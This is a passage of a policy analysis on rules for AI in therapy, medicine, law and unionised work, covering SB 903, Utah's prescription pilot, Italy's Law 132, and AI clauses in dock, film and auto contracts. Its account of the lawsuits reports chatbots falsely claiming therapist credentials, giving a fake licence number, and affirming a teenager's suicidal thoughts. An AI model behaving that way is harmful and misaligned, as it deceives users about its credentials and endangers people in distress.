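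The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the other supporters, including school counsellors and psychologists, the state's union federation, the parent-teacher association, a privacy group and Mental Health America of California, which campaigns for people with mental illness. The state's Board of Psychology also supported the bill, while the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position.

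The opponents included the technology trade group TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and Teladoc, the telemedicine company that had earlier challenged a Texas medical rule. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association also opposed the bill unless its author amended it. Yet a year earlier the medical association had co-sponsored California's title rule with the union SEIU California, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *2025 Legislation Considered by the Board of Behavioral Sciences*.

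Doctors had good reason to support a title rule and oppose SB 903. A title rule stops chatbots from claiming doctors' credentials and leaves their own use of AI alone, whereas SB 903 would have restricted the tools that doctors and hospitals use to screen patients. Doctors and therapists hold similar licences, but a chatbot that asks about symptoms saves a doctor time, while one that talks someone through their grief competes with therapists.

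The doctors and hospitals also argued that the bill duplicated existing law, because practising psychotherapy without a licence was already illegal. But that law may not cover software. In late 2024, the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission that chatbots might fall outside the licensing laws and argued that the same prohibitions should apply to them.

### How the bill shrank

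SB 903 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The April version, described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), would have barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. It defined therapeutic communication to include emotional support, reassurance or empathy for someone in distress, if offered in a clinical or professional setting. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected that this version could outlaw guided journaling and other exercises that patients do between sessions, even when their therapist recommended them.

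By June the general ban had become a ban on advertising companion chatbots as therapy or otherwise claiming to offer therapy through them. A company providing psychotherapy could let AI talk with patients directly if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the AI for that use and the AI complied with federal privacy law. In July the Assembly committee proposed applying the bill's remaining prohibitions only where no licensed professional had reviewed and approved what the AI did. According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the final text let psychotherapy providers use AI only for administrative and supplementary support. It also required a patient's consent before AI could record a session or assess the need for therapy.

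The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override him, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Newsom did sign AB 1979, a nurses' bill on AI in health care, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

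The lopsided votes are surprising, given how many people use chatbots for emotional support. AI companies might have rallied these users, as Uber once rallied its passengers. But SB 903 would have left ChatGPT and other general assistants available as long as nobody marketed them as therapy, so most users had little to lose. The committee's list of supporters and opponents includes no group of people who use chatbots in place of a therapist. TechNet argued on their behalf, warning that every county in California was short of mental health workers and that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that get patients into care faster.

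TechNet's members stood to gain from those tools, and the healthcare workers' union also had a stake in the same clause. The union had recently filed a complaint with state regulators accusing Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, of using an algorithm to decide how urgently people needed mental health care. A mistake in that decision can leave someone in crisis waiting for weeks, and replacing clinicians with software also eliminates their jobs.

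### What went wrong in the documented cases

The Assembly committee's analysis describes three lawsuits over conversations with chatbots. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI intensely for months, alleged that a chatbot on the service had falsely claimed to be a therapist licensed since 1999. The parents of J.F., a Texas boy with autism, alleged that chatbot conversations had made him violent towards them. One of his chatbots, a fictional psychologist, told him his childhood had been robbed from him. The plaintiffs in a case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

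A title rule addresses the false credentials in the Setzer case and the fictional psychologist in J.F.'s. It would not have helped Raine, because the allegations about ChatGPT do not depend on it posing as a therapist. A practice ban might not have helped him either if, like the Illinois act, it exempted products that do not claim to offer therapy.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, adds independent child-safety audits and lets an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These safety duties apply whether or not the company calls its product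 therapy.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine used existing licensing law to sue a company whose users create chatbot characters, asking the court to stop it from practising medicine without a licence. One character, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", had more than 45,000 interactions with users. It gave a state investigator a false medical licence number and offered to do a mental health assessment, according to MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026). A court could rule for the board because of the false licence number alone, which would work like a title rule. If it held that offering the assessment was itself practising medicine, a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor could also be breaking the law.

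Over about a year, California's Board of Behavioral Sciences received a few complaints involving AI in therapy. The examples it gives all concern licensed therapists' own use of AI. One therapist used AI to write notes after the client had declined, one accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and one used AI to guide what they said during a session. People may not think of complaining to a therapists' board about a chatbot, so the lack of chatbot examples does not show that chatbots do less harm. But the complaints suggest that SB 903's rules on therapists' use of AI responded to a real problem.

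The board expected SB 903 to bring about 150 more complaints a year against licensees, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not work out who would act against a chatbot that offered therapy without naming a profession, since four boards might have jurisdiction. Even a well-designed rule would do little against a large AI company if no board was sure that enforcement was its job.

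### How good the advice is

The therapists' associations wrote to the Assembly committee that AI tools cannot reliably identify crises or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians are trained to notice. Tests of some products support this claim. The Senate committee cites a Stanford study that found therapy chatbots could add to the stigma around mental illness and respond dangerously. In one of the study's tests, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and a chatbot gave the height of one.

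Randomised trials have given more encouraging results, at least for people with milder problems. In 2017 a trial with 70 college students compared Woebot, a chatbot that chose among scripted replies, with an e-book about depression. After two weeks the students who used Woebot had significantly fewer symptoms of depression. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, which generates its own replies. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and both groups improved more than people on the waiting list.

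Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list favors the chatbot, because people who receive any attention tend to feel better than people told to wait. Dartmouth staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. The trial was also too small to measure rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance that a trial with about 100 users would include no such case.

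The Assembly committee concluded that chatbots designed for therapy bring small to moderate improvements, about half those from a human therapist using the same method. That comparison comes from a blog post on a website about building apps, so the figure is only a rough guide. The committee also cites a survey in which half of psychiatrists and more than 70% of counsellors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. Both groups know the work better than anyone, but they would also lose clients to a chatbot that did it well. Counsellors, the more worried group, mostly cannot prescribe drugs and earn their living by talking with clients.

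In medicine, the strongest evidence for AI comes from diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that month, which compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

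In a simulated case the patient's answers come from a written record, so the patient doesn't forget a symptom or understate how much they drink. Simulated patients also don't refuse a scan because of the cost or get sicker while waiting for a result. Doctors eventually found an answer in published cases, whereas many people who visit a clinic have a minor complaint that will pass before anyone explains it. The results therefore provide much evidence about the system's reasoning and less about what would happen if patients consulted it alone.

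Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested that last step with chatbots available in 2024. When given written cases, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the same chatbots on the same cases named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. The chatbot users left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but high scores on written cases would not show that they are.

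### What people would do without the chatbot

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends partly on what its users would otherwise have. Research cited by the Assembly committee found that nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and a lack of providers. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* reports that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few mental health providers for the population, and uses the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots. More than 70 million Americans live in places that the federal government classes as short of primary-care doctors, though many of them do have a doctor. The gap is widest in law, where the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too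 little help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

A chatbot helps people who would otherwise have had no one, but it may also draw others away from a therapist who would have done more for them. Let *e* be the benefit of a chatbot as a fraction of the benefit of a course of therapy, *N* the number of users who would otherwise have gone without, and *S* the number who would otherwise have seen a therapist. Measured in courses of therapy, the net gain is

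*eN* − (1 − *e*)*S*.

If *e* is one half, as the committee's rough figure implies, the chatbot does more good than harm whenever *N* is larger than *S*. Suppose that of every 100 users, 80 would otherwise have gone without therapy and 20 would have seen a therapist. The 80 gain the equivalent of 40 courses of therapy and the 20 lose the equivalent of 10, for a net gain of 30.

This leaves out grave harms like those alleged in the lawsuits. For 10,000 users, the gain would be 3,000 courses of therapy. If the chatbot caused grave harm to one user, a ban would be the better policy only if that harm outweighed all 3,000 courses. If it caused grave harm to 100 users, each harm would need to outweigh only 30 courses. People will disagree about how to weigh these harms against the benefits, but much of the dispute is over how often grave harm occurs. The lawsuits show that it can happen, but they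 don't show how many people in similar distress used a chatbot safely or benefited from it.

The average also hides a large difference between users. The committee notes that the benefits appear mainly in people with low to moderate problems, while experts urge strict safeguards for teenagers and people in extreme distress. For someone in a crisis, *e* might well be negative. Screening users and sending the most vulnerable to a person would be sensible, but screening requires the kind of automated assessment that SB 903 would have placed under a professional's review.

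### Prescriptions without a doctor

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow an AI system to prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it as a medical device and the state permitted it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, points out that the bill does not settle who would be liable for a wrong prescription or what would happen to current prescribers. A single system could replace many of them at a cost they could not match.

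Utah started with a smaller step in January 2026, a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

Those reviews can catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, 250 renewals without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.2%, which could still mean as many as 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. To learn whether the true rate is lower, the state would need to keep checking a sample after the first 250. It would also need a comparable error rate for doctors, who make mistakes too when they renew prescriptions in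 a hurry.

Renewing a prescription is easier than making a diagnosis, because a doctor has already decided that the patient needs the medicine. The danger is that the patient has changed since then, perhaps by becoming pregnant or starting another drug. Optometrists raised a similar objection to online vision tests. Utah's pilot could at least show how often such changes occur, if the state tracks patients' outcomes.

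### Lawyers, and Italy's rule for professionals

Anyone may publish general information about the law, but American states generally reserve advice on a particular person's case to lawyers. Chatbots blur that distinction because a user can describe a dispute with a landlord and get an answer tailored to it. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, according to *Canadian Lawyer*.

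The federal government has taken a narrower approach. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which sold an AI service, to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that the service "operates like a human lawyer." Dechert takes the order as proof that existing consumer-protection law covers such claims. Like a title rule, the order targeted the claim, so the commission did not have to decide whether a computer-written demand letter counts as legal practice.

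California has also limited how lawyers may use AI in the practice of law. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that the governor signed these limits on the same day that he vetoed SB 903. Such a rule can protect clients from lawyers who rely too heavily on chatbots, but it does not protect lawyers from chatbots.

Italy applies that idea to every intellectual profession. Article 13 of its Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, lets professionals use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks and requires that their own intellectual work predominate. They must also tell clients in clear and simple language which AI systems they use. In health care, another article leaves the final decision to doctors.

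The Italian rule resembles the division in Illinois between therapy and supporting work, but it covers architects and accountants as well as therapists. It is also harder to apply. When an AI system drafts a forty-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends three hours checking it, the lawyer would comply with the law if work is measured by time spent, but not if it is measured by who wrote the text.

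Article 13 can leave clients worse off even if everyone obeys it. If an AI system came to draft wills with fewer errors than a notary, a notary who let it do most of the work and charged less would be breaking the rule. The requirement to inform clients would still be useful, because it would help them choose between a cheaper automated service and a personal one. Because the article governs professionals, what happens when an Italian asks a chatbot directly depends on older laws against practising a profession without a licence.

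### Matching the rule to the danger

The table compares how the rules treat four kinds of chatbot behaviour. Its examples are Illinois for a practice ban, Utah for conditional permission, and California's SB 243 and SB 1119 for safety duties.

| What the chatbot does | Title rule | Practice ban | Conditional permission | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a licensed therapist | Forbids it | Forbids it | Requires disclosure that it is AI | Require disclosure to known minors |
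| Offers therapy openly as AI, and gives good advice | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it | Allow it |
| Offers therapy openly as AI, and gives dangerous advice | Allows it | Forbids it | Depends on the terms | Require precautions against some dangers |
| Encourages self-harm without claiming to offer therapy | Allows it | Probably does not cover it | Probably does not cover it | Require precautions |

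Rules against chatbots claiming professional titles are a good way to prevent deception, because companies can comply without making their chatbots less useful. These rules don't make the advice itself safer, though users who know they aren't talking to a therapist may be more careful with it.

A practice ban is the only rule in the table that forbids even good advice if no licensed person gave it. The best argument for it is that nobody can tell good advice from bad when it is given, so the state relies on the adviser's training instead. This argument is strong where errors are hidden and grave, as they were in childbirth before 1940, when licensing midwives reduced deaths. It is weaker for someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord and can show the draft to a friend. The argument also assumes that people who lose the chatbot will go to a professional, but many would switch to another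 chatbot that gives similar advice under a different label and has had less testing for that use.

The label matters because the ban applies to companies that call their product therapy, and they are the most likely to have tested it in a trial. Woebot's consumer app had served about 1.5 million people when it closed in 2025. The Assembly committee attributes the closure to difficulties with FDA authorisation and competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not need authorisation because their makers did not sell them as treatment.

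The safety duties avoid this problem because they apply to a chatbot regardless of what its maker calls it, but they cover only a few dangers, chiefly suicide, self-harm and harm to children. A chatbot that tells an adult to stop taking heart medicine could comply with all of them. Conditional permission could fill that gap if its terms included a test of the advice, such as a trial before release and a published rate of serious errors afterwards. Utah's disclosure rules do not require such a test.

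A test would also provide a way to loosen or end the rule. Under the June version of SB 903, FDA approval would have let a chatbot treat patients directly. The Illinois act has no such test, so a chatbot that did better than therapists in every trial still could not lawfully offer therapy there without a human therapist.

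## Dockworkers, actors and car workers who limited automation by contract

Therapists needed legislators to keep chatbots out of their work, but a union that can shut down a port or a film set can get limits on automation directly from employers. The limits are written into a *collective agreement*, the contract that sets pay and conditions for the jobs it covers. A governor cannot veto this contract, but it lasts only a few years and mainly binds the employers that accept it.

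### How a strike threat becomes a rule

American law obliges an employer to bargain with a union that most of its workers have chosen, but not to agree to anything. The union's power comes from what a strike would cost. If automation were the only matter in dispute, an employer should accept a ban on it when

*aY* < *dT*,

where *a* is what automation would save in a year, *Y* is the length of the contract in years, *d* is the employer's loss from each day of a strike and *T* is the number of days the union can hold out.

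Unions have good reason to bargain before automated equipment is installed, because it could keep a port partly running during a strike. Suppose, with invented figures, that automation would save a port operator $10 million a year and that a strike would cost it $4 million a day. A six-year ban on automation would cost the operator $60 million, so it should prefer the ban to any strike longer than 15 days. If automated equipment could keep half the port running without the strikers, the operator would lose only $2 million a day, and the union would have to hold out for 30 days.

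The resulting contract covers the union's members, as well as new recruits and non-members in the same jobs. It does not bind competitors that haven't signed it or the company that builds the AI system.

### The docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. After a three-day strike in autumn 2024, nearly 99% of its voting members approved a six-year contract that raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025). The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that the union had at first refused to accept even semi-automation in any port operation.

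The dockworkers' union had to settle for less than it wanted. Its *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until September 2030. The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". S&P Global (2023) reported a similar ban in the previous contract. The current contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off vessels.

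Employers may introduce other technology, but must first notify the union and negotiate staffing with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, after which an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a semi-automated crane for months, but cannot veto it.

The master contract allows remote operators for new gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. The operator must control the container's movement when the crane serves a ship or a truck, and each crane needs at least one operator whenever ships and trucks are served at the same time. This is a human-presence rule, like the one Minneapolis tried to impose on robotaxis. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing under the contract. But Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers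 promised an extra job per semi-automated crane at existing sites too, and that in New Jersey these workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. If so, the promise goes beyond the contract's wording.

The union can enforce these terms without a regulator. It can demand that a jointly chosen outside firm audit any new technology. A terminal operator that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour despite its promise not to strike.

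### What port employers gained, and who was left out

Employers got six years of labor peace and a way to introduce semi-automated cranes. Both sides called the deal a "win-win", according to *Strike Averted*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has, Labor Notes reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

Employers also pay recruits much less than experienced workers. Starting pay was $27 an hour in October 2024, or 60% of the top rate, and will be $30 in October 2029, or 48% of the top rate at that time. Recruits who stay reach the top rate after four years with at least 800 hours of work in each. People whom a more automated port never hires lose the most, because the contract guarantees staffing for certain machines but not a total number of jobs.

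The contract also affects non-union ports, which aren't parties to it. Shipping lines that have signed must use ILA labour at every port from Maine to Texas where their ships call, and so must new terminals that handle cargo covered by the contract. If a line has not signed, the union may refuse to work on its ships. A line that uses a cheaper non-union terminal therefore risks losing access to dozens of other ports.

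That threat has limits. A union can make employers pay for automation only as long as customers have no cheaper alternative, as the ILA's older bargain over shipping containers shows. Containers allowed shippers to pack cargo away from the docks, which eliminated much of the dockworkers' work. In 1960 an arbitration board made employers pay a royalty on each ton in containers that ILA members had not packed. Dockworkers still receive part of this money as a supplement to their wages. By 2015 the royalties and related charges came to $5.10 a ton, and the union and employers cut them to 55 cents on Caribbean cargo at ports in Florida and along the Gulf. They acknowledged that the full charge made it hard for lines using ILA workers to compete on some routes.

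### Writers and actors

Film and television writers won their first rules on AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Writers Guild of America's guide for its members, explains that AI does not count as a writer under the contract. Studios also may not require a writer to use AI, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers.

The pay rule may be the most effective of these. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot draft a screenplay and then pay a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. The contract treats that writer as the script's first writer, so the studio may use the chatbot's draft but does not save on the writer's fee.

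In 2026 the writers agreed a new contract without a strike. It kept these terms and added a requirement that studios tell the guild when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system and, if the guild asks, discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The guild did not win a right to block a licence, but it still reserves the right to argue that such training is illegal.

The studios got a four-year contract and agreed to put $280 million in new money into the writers' health fund. In return, writers accepted monthly premiums and stricter conditions for coverage. According to the WGA, the annual earnings needed to qualify will rise from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027. That will hurt writers with little work, including many just starting out.

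The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023. Its agreement that year distinguished a *digital replica*, which imitates a real performer, from a *synthetic*, an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but is not recognisable as any real one. The table shows how the rules changed, based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

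| Use of AI | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica that the studio did not create | Consent and benefit contributions, with pay open to negotiation | Also a minimum day's pay, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them |
| Dubbing an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts from July 2027 |
| Altering a performance within what was "scripted" | No new consent needed | The same, but only a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
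| Synthetic in a human role | Studio must notify the union and bargain | Synthetic must also add "significant additional value" |

The 2026 agreement also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. This stops studios from doing the equivalent of keeping half a port running without the strikers.

### The price of a synthetic actor

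SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for more protection against synthetic performers. Under an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a studio that cast a synthetic performer would pay into a union fund what it would have paid a human for the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources ruled this out because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

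The agreement does not define "significant additional value", but it does require a studio to show that a synthetic performer adds value compared with both a real actor in person and a replica of one. If a role is too dangerous to perform, for instance, the union can ask why the studio could not use a replica, for which the actor would be paid. If a studio breaks the rules, an arbitrator may award damages greater than a human performer's pay.

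Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects each case to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. He says the uncertainty over how an arbitrator will rule "is itself a deterrent". This deterrent may work well while synthetics offer only modest savings. If they become much cheaper than human actors, a studio may accept the delay and the risk of damages.

The synthetics test protects established actors better than newcomers. Suppose a film needs a star's character as a teenager. The studio could hire an unknown 17-year-old or, with the star's consent, use a younger-looking replica of the star. The agreement allows replicas to count as human performance, so the test does not stop the studio from choosing the replica. The agreement does give performers who have yet to find work one new protection. Studios may use audition recordings only for casting and may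 not publish them without consent.

Actors' rights also depend on which contract covers the job. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement for commercials requires consent before anyone uses performers' data to train AI. According to the union, it also sets the fee for a replica's performance at one and a half times the usual session fee and removes the cost advantage of synthetic performers. The film and television agreement has a weaker rule on training, which requires studios to notify the union if they are paid to license performances to an outside company for training a public, commercial AI system. Studios don't have to give notice when they train their own systems. None of these rules apply to a production company that has signed no agreement with the union.

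The studios had asked for a fourth year before the next negotiation to make the industry more stable, and they got it. Members approved the deal with 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026).

### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor's Korean union is trying to agree on terms before humanoid robots enter its members' factories. Hyundai presented Atlas, a robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a trade show in January 2026, and the union responded that no such robot should enter a plant without its agreement. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that by June the union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protections.

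Hyundai workers went on strike in July, but accounts differ over why. The headline of Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* (2026) presents the strike as an attempt to stop the robots. Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026) reports Hyundai's reply that the workers' demands concerned pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go to a US plant in 2028. Both accounts may be partly right, because a strike over pay also puts pressure on the company over jobs.

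The union's demand goes further than the dockworkers' contract. If robots may enter only by agreement and no arbitrator can overrule the union, its refusal keeps them out, but only from plants where it bargains. Hyundai has opened a centre at its plant in the US state of Georgia to train Atlas robots, and plans to use about 25,000 of them across Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Boston Dynamics will also test Atlas with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries from 2027 (권, 2026, *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*).

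Hyundai can introduce its Atlas robots in Georgia first, whereas the port employers had to bargain for a place to introduce their equipment. By the time Hyundai wants the robots in Korea, it should know how well they work. If they make cars much more cheaply, Hyundai could also threaten to move production abroad, and the union might then have to accept the robots to keep the Korean plants open.

Subcontracted and temporary workers in Korea have more to fear. Subcontractors' employees have long worked beside Hyundai's permanent staff for lower pay, and since 2010 Korean courts have ruled in several cases that some of them were in fact Hyundai employees. Atlas is likely to start by moving parts around the factory, work that Korean carmakers often contract out. A promise of no layoffs for permanent staff would not help the people who do that work now. It could even make their position worse,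 because Hyundai would have to find its savings among workers without such a promise. Temporary workers absorbed the shocks in Europe's two-tier labour markets in much the same way.

### What the clauses protect

The dockworkers' ban on full automation mainly protects the number of jobs. It applies no matter how few accidents an automated terminal has, and it would not end before 2030 even if every worker were compensated. According to an appendix to the contract, a skilled operator with cameras and sensors can work in two-inch gaps between containers, with precision "comparable to automation". This suggests that human operators do no worse than machines, but it does not show that they prevent injuries.

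The ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes might increase some risks. An operator in an office cannot fall from a crane, although one in the cab may have a better view of the people below. Accident rates at ports with and without remote cranes would help show which arrangement is safer, but the contract does not make the ban depend on them.

Its rules for introducing other technology do more for safety. Before buying equipment, an employer must describe in writing how it will affect safety, productivity and jobs. The equipment may be tried for about 30 days during negotiations, and the later audit checks whether it performs as promised. An employer that promised fewer collisions could have to show there were fewer.

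Most of the actors' clauses on replicas concern consent. An actor may object to a replica of their body in a scene they would have refused to play, even if the studio pays well. The 2026 agreement also forbids studios from using a child performer's replica in nude or sexual scenes, and requires them to guard replicas against theft. These rules would be worth having even if AI eliminated no jobs.

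The writers' terms mostly cover pay and credit. Writers can refuse to use AI tools, which may help those who think the tools make scripts worse, but no clause sets a standard for the finished script. The actors' test for synthetic performers is closer to a quality rule, but a synthetic performer exactly as good as a human actor would fail it, so the test also protects jobs.

None of these contracts limits what AI developers may build or makes it harder for criminals to misuse a model. SAG-AFTRA has sought that kind of protection outside bargaining by supporting SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety.

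### Control over the pace of change

Unions argue that having a say in how quickly AI is introduced is itself a protection. Poydock and Sanders contend in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and what protections they need. The Economic Policy Institute published the paper in November 2026 as part of a series with the American union federation's technology institute. A crane operator may notice that a sensor fails in heavy rain long before head office does. If the employer has to negotiate before installing 50 more of the same cranes, the operator has a chance to raise the problem first.

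Employers answer that delaying automation also has drawbacks. The port employers secured a commitment to improve safety, efficiency and capacity alongside the protections for workers, and they want gantry cranes because they can stack more containers on the same land. Studios object to writing rules for technology they have hardly begun to use. This worry is reasonable, since a rule based on a guess may block harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

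The unions' argument is strongest when somebody uses the extra time to test the system, as the dockworkers' trial period and audit allow. An actors' case might take a month, but the two sides would spend it arguing over whether the synthetic performer adds enough value. That delay may save a role for a human performer, but it is unlikely to uncover a danger.

The unions' control over the pace of automation may also be temporary. The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September. By then employers will know far more about what AI can do without their workers. If it can keep a studio or a port running through a strike, the unions will find it harder to win the same terms again.

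## California's union-sponsored AI laws of 2026

A statute can cover every worker in California, whereas union contracts leave out most of them because only about one in seven belongs to a union. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed eight union-sponsored AI laws. The table follows a list from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and a legal summary by Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

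| Law | Sponsor | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | State union federation and Teamsters | Employers may not discipline or dismiss employees solely on an automated system's output |
| SB 951 | State union federation | Notices of mass layoffs must give details if AI is a substantial cause |
| AB 1883 | State union federation and Teamsters | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system |
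| AB 1331 | State union federation and Teamsters | Employers face limits on surveillance tools in bathrooms, with or without AI |
| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | AI may not independently perform clinical work that requires a licence |
| SB 928 | California Faculty Association | California State University may not replace faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | CFT, a teachers' union | Public school employees and contractors must be people |
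| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request |

### How the unions campaigned

Governor Newsom vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025. In 2026, labour leaders presented him with nine bills and told him that the outcome would affect their support if he ran for president. They won seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and cannot seek another term, so the unions would have had little leverage over him without his national ambitions.

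SB 947 attracted the most organised opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) lists more than 50 opponents, including the state Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Uber, Lyft and the hospital association. Cities, counties and school administrators also opposed the bill because it covered public employers. The unions' main allies were groups concerned with privacy and the technology industry, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action. No employers' association registered support. The coalition therefore differed from the one behind the therapy-chatbot bill, SB 903, in which a union and care providers wanted to keep out the same rival, whereas under SB 947 employers would have to follow the rule themselves.

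Newsom vetoed the therapy bill, which had passed almost unanimously, but signed SB 947, which had passed by 53 votes to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 947 began as a second attempt at SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. In his veto message he accepted that automated systems could harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to innocuous tools. He also opposed banning employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which can help them reward good staff.

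State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, left the parts Newsom had criticised out of SB 947. It does not require employers to announce a system before using it or to tell job applicants about it, and it allows customer ratings. In June, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected that the new bill undid many of the amendments McNerney had accepted to SB 7, covered low-risk uses and would expose even the smallest employers to costly lawsuits. They also warned that it would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias.

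By then, legislators had removed a clause that let workers sue for damages, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They narrowed the bill again over the summer. The table compares the June version with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| Term | June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
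| Human review | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Access to data | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Predictions of behaviour | Barred as a basis for any employment decision | Barred as a basis for punishing workers who exercise their legal rights |

Despite these concessions, the Chamber still opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) listed the association as opposed even after the signing. But McNerney most needed to persuade the governor, who had asked for a narrower bill and got one. That makes it hard to tell how much the unions' threat over the presidential race contributed to his decision to sign.

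Uber and Lyft gained the most from the summer's changes. "Deactivation" is what app companies call cutting off a driver, and California treats app drivers as independent contractors under a 2020 ballot measure. The final law therefore probably does not stop an algorithm from ending a driver's work with no human involved. Its co-sponsors include the Teamsters, who have fought robotaxis alongside app drivers.

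### What employers must do

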